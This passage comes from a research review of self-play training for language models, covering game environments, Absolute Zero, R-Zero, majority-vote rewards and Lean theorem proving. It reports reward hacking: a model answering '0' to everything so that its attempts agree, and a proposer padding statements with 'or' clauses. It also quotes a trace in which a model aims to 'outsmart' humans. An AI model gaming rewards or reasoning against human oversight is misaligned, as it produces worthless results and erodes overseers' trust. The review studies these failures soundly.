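A game that always declares the loser the winner would pass all these tests. To catch such errors, a second model, Qwen3-32B, writes its own version of the game from the rules without seeing GPT-5's code. The two programs must produce the same outcome for every replayed game. Li and colleagues planted 30 faults in SPIRAL's games to measure how well the checks work. The checks detected all 30, and only the comparison with the second program detected the reversed winners.

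This comparison fails if both models misread a rule in the same way, so Li and colleagues also examined ten games by hand. Eight matched their rules exactly. One had an extra ending condition that the rules had left open, and another rounded its scores, which changed the winner in 12 of 20,000 test cases.

The collection contains 26 of the 80 games GPT-5 proposed, plus SPIRAL's three. Li and colleagues expanded these 29 games into 336 variants, of which 163 change a game's rules or size and 173 change only how the game appears in text.

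### A baseline for games the model rarely sees

With hundreds of variants, a training run meets each one only a few times, and a running average for each variant and seat becomes unreliable. GameSmith's alternative, CRAB, combines two estimates of the reward a seat normally earns. One is the average ȳ of the other n games in the batch with the same rules, size and seat. The other is a prediction m from a simple linear model, fitted to earlier batches, that takes the rules, size and seat as input:

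b = (n·ȳ + κ·m) ÷ (n + κ)

The number κ, set to 4, determines how much the prediction counts. Each sampled variant is normally played five times, so n, the number of other games, is also 4, and their average and the prediction have equal weight. If the other four games were three wins and a loss, their average is 0.5. With a prediction of 0.1, the baseline is 0.3.

CRAB also adjusts for the position in which the player made each move:

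advantage = R − b − 0.5·V

The template computes V, which runs from −1 for a lost position to +1 for a won one. With a baseline of 0.3, if the player goes on to win, a move gets an advantage of +0.7 in an even position and +1.0 in a poor one (V = −0.6).

Li and colleagues checked the baseline by freezing a partly trained model and having it play 1,500 games. CRAB's mean squared error was 0.096, compared with 0.240 for the batch average alone and 0.129 for the prediction alone.

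### The teacher's share

GameSmith does not start with self-play. Qwen3-32B plays the games against itself, and the smaller model learns to reproduce its reasoning and moves, a process known as distillation. Self-play comes afterwards. To find out what the games contribute, Li and colleagues also distilled the same teacher's solutions to ordinary problems in logic, spatial reasoning and mathematics, using the same number of tokens (word-pieces). The figures are averages over 13 benchmarks:

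| Starting model | Before | Distilled: non-game problems | Distilled: SPIRAL's games | Distilled: GameSmith | GameSmith after self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 45.5 | 60.8 | 60.6 | 62.5 | 64.9 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 53.5 | 67.2 | 68.4 | 70.3 | 73.1 |
| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct | 43.1 | 53.7 | 42.7 | 47.9 | 48.8 |
| GLM-4-9B | 54.3 | 61.8 | 62.7 | 65.1 | 65.4 |

On Qwen3-4B-Base, distillation accounts for 17.0 of the 19.4 points gained and self-play for the other 2.4. The self-play figure may be slightly too high, because its scores come from selected checkpoints while the distilled models use their final weights. The gain is probably real, since the self-play model stayed above its starting score at every checkpoint tested. The self-play runs averaged about 760 GPU hours each, compared with about 23 for training each distilled model.

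Most of the teacher's contribution does not depend on games either. The non-game problems alone raised Qwen3-4B-Base to 60.8, 1.7 points below its score with the GameSmith games. The games have the advantage of needing no answer key, whereas the non-game set kept only solutions that matched known answers. On Mistral-Nemo, however, the non-game problems worked much better than either set of games, and SPIRAL's games slightly lowered the model's score.

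The benefit of self-play depended on the baseline. With RAE on the same games, Qwen3-8B-Base still rose from 70.3 to 72.0, but Qwen3-4B-Base reached only 62.7, and Mistral-Nemo and GLM-4 fell slightly below their distilled scores. Self-play only slightly improved skill at the games themselves. On variants outside the training set, GameSmith's distilled model won 39.7% of its best-of-three matches against Qwen3-4B-Instruct, and self-play raised this to 42.5%.

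SPIRAL improved the same base model by 10.5 points without a teacher. That suggests self-play can bring out some of the abilities that distillation does, which would leave less for self-play to add after distillation. Liu and colleagues did not compare SPIRAL with equally long reinforcement learning on ordinary problems, so their experiments cannot show that games were necessary.

### Format, patterns and strategy

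GameSmith's results depend on the teacher's written reasoning and can't be explained by learning the answer format alone. When Li and colleagues deleted the reasoning and kept only the moves, Qwen3-4B-Base's average fell from 45.5 to 28.8, and the model learned to begin almost every response with the final answer. With the reasoning included, about 1,000 recorded examples raised its average to 62.3, almost the full gain from distillation. Because so few examples were enough, the model was probably learning to use abilities it already had.

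In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, Nagar and Tan (2026) trained three models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters to choose the best move in tic-tac-toe positions. They trained the models with GRPO, using a perfect solver's moves as the correct answers, rather than through self-play. The trained models chose a best move 27% to 76% of the time, compared with at most 8% for untrained models forced into the same answer format.

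That skill depended heavily on how the board was written. The best model's accuracy fell from 73% to 44% when Nagar and Tan replaced a description in words with a board drawn in text characters. When they rotated or reflected a board, the model chose the corresponding move only about 57% of the time.

Nagar and Tan also examined the models' internal activity. Training made the stage of the game stand out, while symmetry and strategic situations, such as having to block an opponent, remained faint. Faint information can still influence a move, and the models beat random play by a wide margin in positions with many options. But much of what they learned seems to be how to better use information already visible in the prompt.

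Nie and colleagues tested strategic calculation more directly. Qwen3.5-9B solved famous games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma when they were named. Given unnamed payoff tables, it found a strategy pair close to equilibrium in 34% of games with two options per player, 18% with three and 2% with five, even counting the best of four attempts. Giving the model solved examples reduced its success rate on two-option games to 10%.

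Training on tables with two or three options helped with larger ones. Success on five-option games rose to 61% when the model learned from solved equilibria. When exploitability was the only feedback, success averaged 37% across three training runs, which ranged from 14% to 58%. A policy that always picked the safest option succeeded 28% of the time. Nie and colleagues conclude that the trained models compute approximate equilibria, though they almost always fail on full games with twelve options.

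Better results at tic-tac-toe or Kuhn poker are weak evidence of strategic reasoning, since a model's training data probably describes both games many times. GameSmith's new rules make recall less useful, and its text variants should teach a model to ignore notation. A player that fully understood the games would do equally well in every notation. As Qwen3-4B-Base trained through self-play, the variance in average reward between different notations for the same game fell from 0.70 to 0.50 by step 30, then stopped falling.

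## Absolute Zero: a model that writes its own coding problems

Unlike GameSmith, *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) has the model under training write its own problems and rewards it for making them suitably hard. The model is given no human problems or answers. A program that runs code, called the executor, checks both the problems and the answers. Other groups have since tried to replace the executor with agreement among the model's own answers. Their models improved at first, but many then collapsed.

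### Hiding one part of a program run

Each problem starts as a triple: a program, an input, and an output. The proposer writes the program and the input, and the executor runs the program on that input to get the output. The solver then receives part of the triple and has to supply the rest.

One program from the training runs sorts a list of n numbers, multiplies the smallest by n, the next by n − 1 and so on, and adds up the results. For the input [3, 1, 4, 2] it returns 4 + 6 + 6 + 4 = 20. A program like this can give rise to three kinds of problem:

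- In deduction, the solver sees the program and the input and predicts the output, 20.
- In abduction, the solver sees the program and the output and looks for an input. [4, 3, 2, 1] is as good an answer as the original, because it also gives 20.
- In induction, the solver sees a short description with some pairs of inputs and outputs, and writes the program. The program must also work on pairs that the solver has not seen, so one that merely lists the known answers fails.

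The executor accepts a proposed program only if it runs without errors, returns a value, uses no forbidden modules (such as those for random numbers and dates), and gives the same output twice in a row. The last check matters because a program whose output varies has no single right answer.

Training starts from one triple, whose function returns its input unchanged. The untrained model writes the first problems from it. After that, the proposer sees six earlier triples each time and has to write something different. The same model is both proposer and solver. Like SPIRAL, Absolute Zero keeps a separate baseline for each role and problem type, six in total.

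### Rewarding the proposer

The solver earns 1 for a right answer, −0.5 for a wrong one in the right format, and −1 for a badly formatted one. The proposer loses a point if its problem fails the executor's checks. Otherwise its reward depends on the solve rate, the share of the solver's eight attempts that succeed:

reward = 0 if the solve rate is 0 or 1, and 1 − solve rate otherwise

The last column of this table gives an alternative reward, 1 − 2 × |solve rate − ½|, which is highest when the solver succeeds half the time:

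| Successes in 8 attempts | Solve rate | Absolute Zero | Alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 12.5% | 0.875 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 25% | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 50% | 0.5 | 1 |
| 6 | 75% | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 7 | 87.5% | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 100% | 0 | 0 |

In Absolute Zero, the proposer earns the most when the solver succeeds once in eight attempts, and nothing when the solver fails all eight. Extremely hard problems therefore earn little on average, because the solver usually fails every attempt. If the solver's true chance of success is q, the proposer's average reward is (1 − q) − (1 − q)⁸, where the second term removes the cases with no success. This average peaks at 0.65 when q is about 26%, and is only 0.13 when q is 2%.

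The exact shape of this reward seems to matter little. Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025) tried the alternative reward in Absolute Zero for *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, and final validation accuracy fell by 2%. In one experiment with a 7-billion-parameter model, Zhao and colleagues stopped training the proposer altogether, and the final score fell only from 46.8 to 45.4. Reducing variety lowered the score more, to 43.8 without earlier triples in the proposer's prompt and to 43.3 with deduction problems alone.

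A problem can also pass every check and still be useless for training. In theorem proving, for example, proposers have drifted toward contrived problems. Absolute Zero's problems are short, self-contained functions, whereas later self-play systems for software agents work in real code repositories.

### Results by model size

Zhao and colleagues tested their models on three coding benchmarks and six mathematics benchmarks. The overall score is the mean of the coding average and the mathematics average:

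| Starting model | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 35.0 | 40.7 | 5.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 40.2 | 50.4 | 10.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 40.1 | 53.3 | 13.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.8 | 46.8 | 7.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 42.1 | 50.1 | 8.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.0 | 19.2 | 3.2 |

Although the training problems were all about code, mathematics scores improved most. The largest coder model's score rose from 20.2 to 43.0 in mathematics and from 60.0 to 63.6 in coding.

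Zhao and colleagues conclude that larger models gain more. This is clear for the coder models, which had extra training on code, but the gains of the two general Qwen models differed by only 1 point (7.0 and 8.0). The 14-billion coder model also started 8 points behind the general model of the same size in mathematics, so some of its large gain may be mathematical ability that it already had but rarely showed.

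### Comparison with human data

The 7-billion-parameter coder model scored 50.4 overall, 1.8 points above the best earlier model of its size, Open-Reasoner-Zero, which had trained on 57,000 human problems in mathematics and science. In coding, it scored 61.6, against 61.3 for the best model trained on human coding problems. In mathematics, it scored 39.1, below Open-Reasoner-Zero at 41.6 and two other models trained on human mathematics problems, at 44.3 and 45.8. The overall score is the average of the two subjects, so a model that does fairly well in both can outscore a specialist in one.

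The starting models differ too. Open-Reasoner-Zero started from the general Qwen2.5-7B and reached 48.6. Absolute Zero raised the same model to 46.8, so training on human problems still gave a slightly better result. Absolute Zero also matched the 46.7 of Qwen's own instruction-tuned version, which had learned from more than a million examples. "Zero data" refers only to this stage of training, since all these models had already learned from enormous amounts of human text and code.

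### A worrying reasoning trace

At step 132 of training, while working on a new problem, the Llama model wrote that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues call this an "uh-oh moment". They report several similar traces from this model and say that such systems still need human oversight.

The context makes the line less alarming. The model had been prompted to write a program whose output is hard to work out, described as an IQ test for a "test subject". Just before the line, it had set out to write a ludicrously convoluted function to keep other models guessing. It was probably elaborating on its instructions, and nothing in the paper suggests that it acted on a wider aim. Still, the reward depended only on the solve rate and the executor's checks, so training would not have discouraged this kind of reasoning.

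### More reliable answers, less variety

Chae and colleagues asked whether Absolute Zero teaches a model to solve new problems or to solve familiar ones more reliably. They used pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. For example, a model that solves one problem half the time and another 2% of the time has a pass@1 of 26%. With 200 attempts it will almost certainly solve both, so its pass@200 is about 99%. If training raises the first rate to 95% and lowers the second to zero, pass@1 rises to 47.5% but pass@200 falls to 50%.

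The 3- and 7-billion-parameter coder models showed a mild version of this pattern. After self-play, they did better than before when given few attempts but worse when given many. The drop with many attempts was not statistically significant, so the experiment does not establish that the models lost any abilities. It does suggest that much of the improvement came from the models giving good answers more often.

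Chae and colleagues also argue that self-play cannot produce solutions to which the starting model gives zero probability. Taken literally, this rules out very little, because a language model gives almost every text some tiny probability. In practice, training can reinforce a solution only if the model samples it.

The models' entropy, a measure of how widely they spread their probability over possible next words, fell during training, as it does in ordinary reinforcement learning with a verifier. Entropy stayed higher in the proposer role than in the solver role, and higher overall when only the solver learned. As entropy falls, attempts become more alike and rare solutions less likely.

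The proposer produced harder problems over time. Chae and colleagues took 800 deduction problems from different stages of training and had two models attempt each one eight times. The models solved the later problems less often and wrote longer answers to them. The trained 7-billion-parameter model adjusted its answer length to the difficulty more than the untrained one did.

### R-Zero: a majority vote in place of the executor

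An executor can check a program's output but not the answer to a mathematics problem written in words. For such problems, *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses a majority vote. Two copies of a model become separate proposer and solver models. The solver writes ten answers to each new problem, and the most common one becomes the label, which is treated as correct.

The proposer's reward uses the alternative formula from the table above, but replaces the solve rate with the share of answers that match the majority. The reward is highest when five of the ten answers agree. A penalty for near-duplicate problems in the same batch encourages variety. In each round, the trained proposer writes 8,000 problems, and R-Zero keeps those with between three and seven matching answers. The solver then trains on them, receiving a reward of 1 for each answer that matches the label and 0 for any other.

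On mathematics benchmarks, R-Zero scored one to four points higher than Absolute Zero with each of four starting models, though it also had the advantage of practising mathematics directly. The labels, however, got worse. Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o answer 200 problems from each of the first three rounds and compared its answers with the labels. They made a second check with Gemini, and also tried a version in which one model plays both roles. These are the results for Qwen3-4B-Base, which scored 42.6 in mathematics before training:

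| Round | Score | Labels right (GPT-4o) | Labels right (Gemini) | Score, one model | Labels right, one model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.1 | 79% | 71% | 47.3 | 63% |
| 2 | 48.4 | 69% | 56% | 47.0 | 47% |
| 3 | 49.1 | 63% | 49% | 45.6 | 33% |
| 4 | 46.5 | not tested | 42% | 43.9 | 34% |

The game's rules partly explain the fall in label accuracy. The proposer earns the most for problems that divide the solver's answers, and majority votes are least reliable on those problems. If five answers share a mistake and three are correct, the five wrong answers earn 1 and the correct ones earn 0. Answers can also differ because the question is ambiguous. The filter is meant to remove many such problems by requiring at least three matching answers. Without it, the model's average on general reasoning benchmarks fell from 31.2 to 26.7.

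Wrong labels cannot fully explain the later decline. A model with 0.6 billion parameters peaked after the first round, when 71% of its labels were right, while the 4-billion-parameter model was still improving in the third round, when 49% of its labels were right. Huang and colleagues suspect that training a model only on its own output also makes it less varied and amplifies its biases.

*Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) describes a variant that adds back a small amount of human data. The proposer gets a few human examples when it writes problems, and the solver trains on medium-difficulty problems from both human and synthetic sources.

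### Training on one's own consensus

R-Zero changes both the problems and the labels, so it is hard to tell which causes a decline. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) kept the problems fixed. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B existing mathematics problems without the answers. The model wrote 32 answers to each problem, and every answer that matched the majority earned a reward of 1.

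At first this worked about as well as training on the true answers. At its best, the model scored roughly twice as high on unseen competition problems as it had before training. But on DAPO, a set of 17,398 difficult problems, accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while a model trained on the true answers kept improving. The reward rose sharply just as accuracy fell. By the end, the model was writing nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost any question.

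Always answering "0" is the best possible strategy under the reward, because it makes all thirty-two attempts at a problem agree, even a hard one on which they would usually differ. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives two examples from Qwen2.5-3B. On a problem about making a sugar solution of a given strength, the model correctly worked out that it needed 68.4 grams of sugar, then gave 0 as its final answer. It also derived the right formula for the top speed of a wheel and again answered 0. Both answers earned the full reward.

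*Co-rewarding* (2025) also reports that majority voting can damage only the final answer. The reasoning before it stayed largely intact, and the model performed about as well on other kinds of task as before the collapse. The random text in Shafayat and colleagues' experiment shows that the damage can go further.

Shafayat and colleagues found three ways to delay or avoid the collapse. One is to stop training when accuracy falls on a small set of problems with known answers; 1% of DAPO was enough. Another is to take the majority labels from the original model and never update them, so that the model can't raise its reward by changing the majority answer. This kept training stable and gave similar results. The last is to train only on the easiest third of the problems, where agreement is a better sign that an answer is correct.

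### Rewards with and without a gate

Most attempts to prevent collapse change the reward. Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Survive or Collapse* that which problems enter the training pool matters more. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on a deduction-only version of Absolute Zero and varied the rewards separately from the gate, the filter that admits problems to the pool.

The solver had one of two rewards. The truth-checked reward is 1 if an answer matches the executor's output and 0 otherwise. For the consensus reward, the solver writes 16 answers to each problem, and each answer earns k/16, where k is the number of those answers that match it, including itself. This reward doesn't use the executor's output.

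The proposer earned 1 minus the solve rate. In some runs, the solver's answers were checked against the executor's output, and in others against the proposer's own claim about that output. Unlike Absolute Zero's, this formula makes no exception for a solve rate of zero, so an impossible problem earns the most.

The gate admits a program to the pool only if it runs and gives the same output twice. When the gate is off, any proposal in a readable format gets in.

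Python programs can behave in messy ways, and the model had seen a great deal of Python before. Pu and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment in a small language of their own with 15 operators, such as ADD and MAX, and two whole-number variables. Every valid program in this language returns a single whole number, which is always the same for the same input. The table gives the share of test problems that each model solved:

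| Proposer's reference | Solver's reward | Gate | Python | Small language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | | 0.14 | 0.53 |
| Executor | Truth-checked | On | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Executor | Consensus | On | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Own claim | Consensus | On | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Executor | Truth-checked | Off | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Own claim | Truth-checked | Off | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Executor | Consensus | Off | 0.002 | 0.38 |
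| Own claim | Consensus | Off | 0.007 | 0.18 |

With the gate, all three Python models learned, even the one whose reward never used the executor's output. They also improved at predicting inputs and writing code. Without the gate, every Python model fell below 0.01.

### Why wrong answers can earn full reward

Suppose ten of the solver's 16 answers share the same mistake and the other six are right. Under the consensus reward, each wrong answer earns 10/16, or 0.625, and each right answer earns 6/16, or 0.375. The group's average is 0.53 and its standard deviation is 0.12, so the wrong answers get an advantage of +0.77 and the right ones −1.29. Training therefore makes the mistake more common. Once all 16 answers contain it, each earns a reward of 1 and all the advantages are zero, so training on this problem doesn't move the model back towards the right answer.

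Pu and colleagues measured the damage by subtracting the solver's true accuracy from its consensus reward. Without the gate, this gap rose to almost 1 within about 200 steps in the Python runs, meaning the solver's attempts agreed almost completely on wrong answers. With the gate, the gap stayed close to zero, probably because when a program has one definite output, separate attempts can agree most easily by working through it correctly.

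Truth-checked solvers failed in Python for another reason. The ungated pool filled with programs whose output depended on random internal ordering, on how Python displays decimals, or on side effects. An answer that matches one run of such a program may not match the next, so the reward is a poor measure of how well the solver reasoned.

### A better-informed proposer

Among the ungated Python runs with a consensus reward, the one whose proposer had access to the executor's output collapsed faster. Pu and colleagues call this the Grounded Proposer Paradox. They explain that such a proposer writes cleaner and better-structured programs, on which the solver's attempts agree more easily. Since the solver's reward doesn't depend on whether its answers are correct, easier agreement speeds up the collapse.

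The evidence for this explanation is weak. Elsewhere in the paper, Pu and colleagues say that agreement is easiest on ambiguous problems, which would mean that clean programs slow the collapse. In the small language, the run with the better-informed proposer also ended higher, at 0.38 compared with 0.18 for the other run. The Python result does show that giving the proposer better information does not prevent the collapse when the solver learns from consensus alone.

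### Leaks in the gate

A real filter sometimes lets bad problems through. Pu and colleagues simulated this by admitting each rejected program with a fixed probability, in runs where neither role's reward used the executor's output.

At a leak rate of 5%, the gap between consensus and accuracy on the training problems rose from 0.16 to 0.44, while accuracy on the Python test barely changed, from 0.674 to 0.668. Python accuracy was still 0.651 at a leak rate of 20%, but fell to 0.004 at 40%. This collapse was not visible in a broader score that averaged the Python test with easier and less closely related ones. At the 40% leak rate, the broader score was 0.329, slightly above its starting value of 0.313.

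A strict gate also limits the supply of new problems. Late in training, fewer than 1% of proposals entered the pool. Learning was fast for the first 160 steps, slowed as the model reused old problems, and stopped after about 440. Admitting bad programs did not help, and the share of proposals admitted rose only in runs that had already collapsed. Pu and colleagues suggest adding problems from outside instead.

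They also tested whether a model can tolerate leaks once it has become stable, by keeping the gate strict for 150 steps and then allowing a 5% leak. At step 500 this model scored 0.481, compared with 0.686 for one with a strict gate throughout. Oddly, the late leak did much more harm than the same leak from the start, which lowered the score by less than 0.01. Ordinary variation between training runs may account for some of the difference.

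### How much the gate decides

Pu and colleagues conclude that the gate, rather than the reward, determines whether self-play is stable. The results in the small language limit this claim. Without a gate, truth-checked solvers scored 0.50 and 0.58 there, close to their starting score of 0.53, so the reward determined whether ungated solvers held steady or fell to 0.38 or 0.18. The test had only 150 problems, which gives each score a standard error of about 0.04, so it is unclear whether the gated model with the same reward, at 0.61, did better than the ungated one at 0.58.

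Pu and colleagues reply that the small language itself acts as a gate, because its programs cannot have ambiguous outputs. But if any source of well-defined problems counts as a gate, Shafayat and colleagues' model also had one, because its problems came from mathematics competitions and had definite answers. The consensus reward still led to collapse.

The gated consensus runs may have avoided collapse because they were short. Shafayat and colleagues used 16 problems per step, and their model's accuracy peaked after some 6,400 to 9,600 problems. Pu and colleagues used eight per step for at most 700 steps, or 5,600 problems. Difficulty may also matter, since Shafayat and colleagues found that training on easier problems delayed the collapse. A gate that checks whether a problem has a definite answer does not check whether the solver's majority answer is likely to be correct.

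## Self-guided self-play in theorem proving

Formal mathematics gives self-play a stricter verifier than a code executor. Lean is a programming language for writing theorems and proofs, and its checker accepts a proof only if every step follows by the rules of logic. The proposer only has to write the statement of a theorem, because Lean can check any proof of it without an answer key. False statements do little harm, since attempts to prove them fail. The checker can have bugs, however. Rute (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List*, describes a few invalid proofs that passed because of a bug in Lean's outer layer, and the release notes of Lean (2026) report a fix to a more serious bug in its core.

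A true statement can also be useless for training if it is trivial, or hard only because it is long and convoluted. Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, treat theorems as a network with links between those that are about equally hard for a model. If the network is well enough connected and a proposer moves at random from proved theorems to their neighbours, the number of provable theorems grows exponentially with the number of rounds. But the new theorems could all be increasingly complicated arithmetic problems.

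### Building on solved theorems

The usual way to train a theorem prover is expert iteration, in which the model attempts a set of theorems, trains on its correct proofs and tries again. Learning stalls once the remaining theorems are too hard. *STP* (Dong and Ma, 2025) reports a case in which only 131 of 2.5 million attempts at unproved theorems succeeded.

Their Self-play Theorem Prover (STP) adds a proposer to supply easier practice. It sees a theorem that the model has already proved, the proof, and a lemma (a smaller result) used in that proof, and writes a related statement. The solver makes 32 attempts at each new statement. The proposer then trains on statements that meet three conditions:

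- The solver proves them in one to eight of the 32 attempts.
- The proof uses the lemma.
- The proof is not unusually short for the length of the statement. This removes the worst fifth, which tend to be complicated statements with little behind them.

STP also gives more weight to statements that resemble the theorems still unproved, so that the proposer does not settle on one topic.

The proposer turned the theorem that 1 + x² ≤ (1 + x)² for x between 0 and 1 into the harder statement that 1 + xⁿ ≤ (1 + x)²ⁿ for every whole number n ≥ 1. Another of its statements was that dividing xⁿ − 1 by x − 1 leaves a remainder of at most 1, which is true but odd, because the remainder is always 0.

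STP proved 28.5% of the roughly 89,000 statements in LeanWorkbook, compared with 13.2% for the best earlier system. That system used a different model, but STP also did better than expert iteration when Dong and Ma started both from the same model. Many of the remaining statements have no proof. Dong and Ma examined 20 of them by hand and found that 13 were unprovable, often because an assumption was missing.

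*LeanConjecturer* (2025) points out that STP's statements still clustered around particular topics, and that the changing mix of data made training unstable. Dong and Ma dealt with the instability by starting again from the original model and training it on existing proofs and correct proofs of difficult statements from self-play to produce their final model.

### Adding a guide

Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, start from the theorems that the model has not solved. They also add a guide, a model that scores each new statement for relevance and clarity. The method is called Self-Guided Self-Play (SGS). The solver, proposer and guide all start as copies of DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters that had already trained extensively on Lean. Each round has four steps:

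1. For every unsolved target theorem, the proposer writes one simpler statement that should help to prove it.
2. The solver makes eight attempts at every target and every new statement, and Lean checks them.
3. The guide scores each new statement against its target.
4. The solver trains on its correct proofs, but only for problems it solved in at most half its attempts. The proposer trains on its own reward.

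The proposer's reward is the product of two scores. One, the solve-rate score, is 1 minus the solve rate, as in Absolute Zero, except that it is zero if every attempt failed or the statement is among the easiest 30% in the round.

The guide rates relevance from 0 to 5 and the complexity of the conclusion from 0 to 4, and gives 1 for redundancy if the statement has unnecessary premises. A complexity of 3 or 4 makes the guide score zero. Otherwise:

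guide score = relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy)

Negative totals count as zero, and the maximum is 8. Suppose the target is a theorem about the side lengths of a triangle, and the proposer writes three statements:

| | Tangle of "or" clauses | Related alternatives, with a spare premise | One clear inequality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 1 of 8 | 1 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Solve-rate score | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.5 |
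| Relevance | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Complexity | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Redundancy | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Guide score | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Reward | 0 | 2.6 | 3.5 |

The clear inequality would rank last on difficulty alone, but with the guide it receives the highest reward, provided it is not among the easiest 30%. SGS then rescales the rewards so that the highest in the round is 1 and the lowest is 0.

In SGS, the solver still trains on a contrived statement if it finds a proof, and the guide only makes the proposer less likely to write similar ones. Pu and colleagues contrast this with their own gate, which keeps bad problems out of the training pool.

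### Results on 3,323 theorems

Bailey and colleagues started with a large set of problems that software had translated into Lean. They removed those that existing provers could easily prove or could disprove, and took 5,000 of the rest. They then removed the ones that GPT-5 mini classified as unprovable, which left 3,323 target problems. Training ran for about 200 rounds, with around 1,600 attempts at each target. The main measure is the cumulative solve rate, the share of targets the model has proved at least once during training.

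Bailey and colleagues compared SGS with three kinds of reinforcement learning on the targets alone. The best baseline, like SGS's solver, trained only on correct proofs of problems with a solve rate of at most one half. They tuned the learning rate for each baseline and reused the best one's setting for SGS, so SGS had no advantage in learning-rate tuning. Based on curves fitted to each run, SGS's estimated final solve rate was 7% above that of the best baseline. SGS passed that baseline's estimated final rate in fewer than 80 rounds.

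The baseline left 1,346 targets unsolved after 4 million generations (outputs, which the paper uses to measure computing effort). SGS solved almost 10% of these, but with 8 million generations. The comparison also covers only problems the baseline failed to solve, and a second baseline run would probably have solved some of them by chance. The difference in overall solve rate is therefore better evidence.

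SGS also overtook STP after about 1 million generations on the same theorems. In this comparison, STP used its released code with a larger batch size and the learning rate that worked best for expert iteration.

After 6.3 million generations, the 7-billion-parameter model had solved more targets than DeepSeek-Prover-V2-671B, a model almost a hundred times larger, solved with four attempts at each. The small model had trained on these targets for many rounds, and a single success at any point counted. The large model had no such training and made about 13,000 attempts in total, so the small model had produced more than 470 times as many outputs. The result shows that long training on a fixed set of problems can make up for a much smaller model size on those problems. It does not show that the small model had become the better prover, and it is little evidence of how the model would perform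 on new theorems.

Bailey and colleagues also looked at the last 300 targets that SGS solved. As the solver got closer to proving a target, more of the statements written for that target were suitable for training. One would expect this if the statements were useful stepping stones. But the solver was also improving in general, which would make more statements solvable whether or not they helped with the target.

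### What each part contributes

Removing parts of SGS gives better evidence about why it works:

| Version | Proposer sees the target | Proposer trains | Guide | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No conditioning | No | Yes | No | No better than the best baseline |
| Frozen proposer | Yes | No | No | Better than the baseline |
| No guide | Yes | Yes | No | Fitted final rate of 65.5% |
| Full SGS | Yes | Yes | Yes | Fitted final rate of 67.1% |

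Without a target, the proposer still wrote many statements of suitable difficulty, but they did not help the solver prove more targets. The version without the guide used the same reward but did much better. Most of SGS's advantage over the baseline therefore comes from writing statements for particular unsolved theorems, and a smaller part comes from the guide.

A similar approach has worked for coding problems. In *Test-Time Self-Play*, Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov and colleagues (2026) trained a model on problems it wrote itself, all related to one target problem, without checking any answers to the target. This raised the share of correct answers on a selection of hard programming problems by 35 percentage points. It did not help when the starting model almost never found the right answer, so related practice problems may not be enough for targets far beyond a model's ability.

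The solver soon learned to prove most of the statements the frozen proposer wrote. As the useful statements ran out, training became ordinary reinforcement learning on the targets.

Without the guide, the proposer began writing many more statements that the solver could sometimes prove after about 4 million generations, but their quality fell. Over 80% of them had conclusions joined by "or", compared with fewer than 10% of the targets, and the average conclusion became almost ten times as long as a target's. These statements let the proposer hack its reward, even though every proof is valid. An "or" statement is true if any one of its parts is true, so the proposer can hide a provable claim among irrelevant ones. The solver then fails some attempts because it has trouble finding the right part, and the proposer earns a high difficulty score without posing a better mathematical problem.

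With the guide, the length of conclusions and the share containing "or" stayed close to those of the targets. This is weak evidence that the statements were better, because the guide's instructions explicitly penalise long conclusions and those containing "or". The solve rate is stronger evidence, and it was higher with the guide throughout training.

### When the solver stops varying its proofs

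The proposer also depends on the solver making varied attempts. If a solver has a 50% chance of proving a statement and its eight attempts are independent, they will all succeed or all fail less than 1% of the time. If the solver writes nearly the same proof every time, almost every statement will have a solve rate of 0 or 1, which earns the proposer nothing.

Bailey and colleagues saw this when they trained the solver with CISPO, which, like GRPO, compares each attempt with other attempts at the same problem. The solver's entropy fell rapidly, its solve rates clustered near 0% and 100%, and the proposer stopped learning. SGS then ended with essentially the same estimated solve rate as CISPO alone.

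Entropy stayed stable during self-play under the rule that ignores problems solved more than half the time. Under the same rule, entropy declined when the solver trained on the targets alone, so a steady supply of new statements probably helped preserve variety. Bailey and colleagues don't rule out methods like CISPO, but say these would need an extra measure, such as a reward for entropy or a penalty for drifting from the starting model.

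### How reliable is the estimated plateau?

The estimated final solve rates come from fitting an S-shaped curve to each run:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ [1 + (C_mid ÷ C)^B]

R(C) is the cumulative solve rate after C generations, R₀ is the starting rate and A is the plateau. The model has made half of its eventual gain after C_mid generations, and B controls how sharply the curve rises. If B is 1, reaching 90% of the gain takes nine times as many generations as reaching half of it.

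Bailey and colleagues left the first 100,000 generations out of the fit because the rapid early gains distorted it. Removing the last 30% of the data from the main SGS run lowered the estimated plateau by 1.6%. They also refitted the curve 100 times, each time to a random half of the data, and advise caution about differences smaller than the 1.1% standard deviation of those estimates.

The guide's advantage of 1.6 points is only slightly larger. If both estimates are equally uncertain, the standard deviation of their difference is also about 1.6 points. Refitting a single run also does not show how much the result would change if the whole training run were repeated. The fitted plateaus are therefore weak evidence that the guide raises the final solve rate, although the measured curves also favour it.

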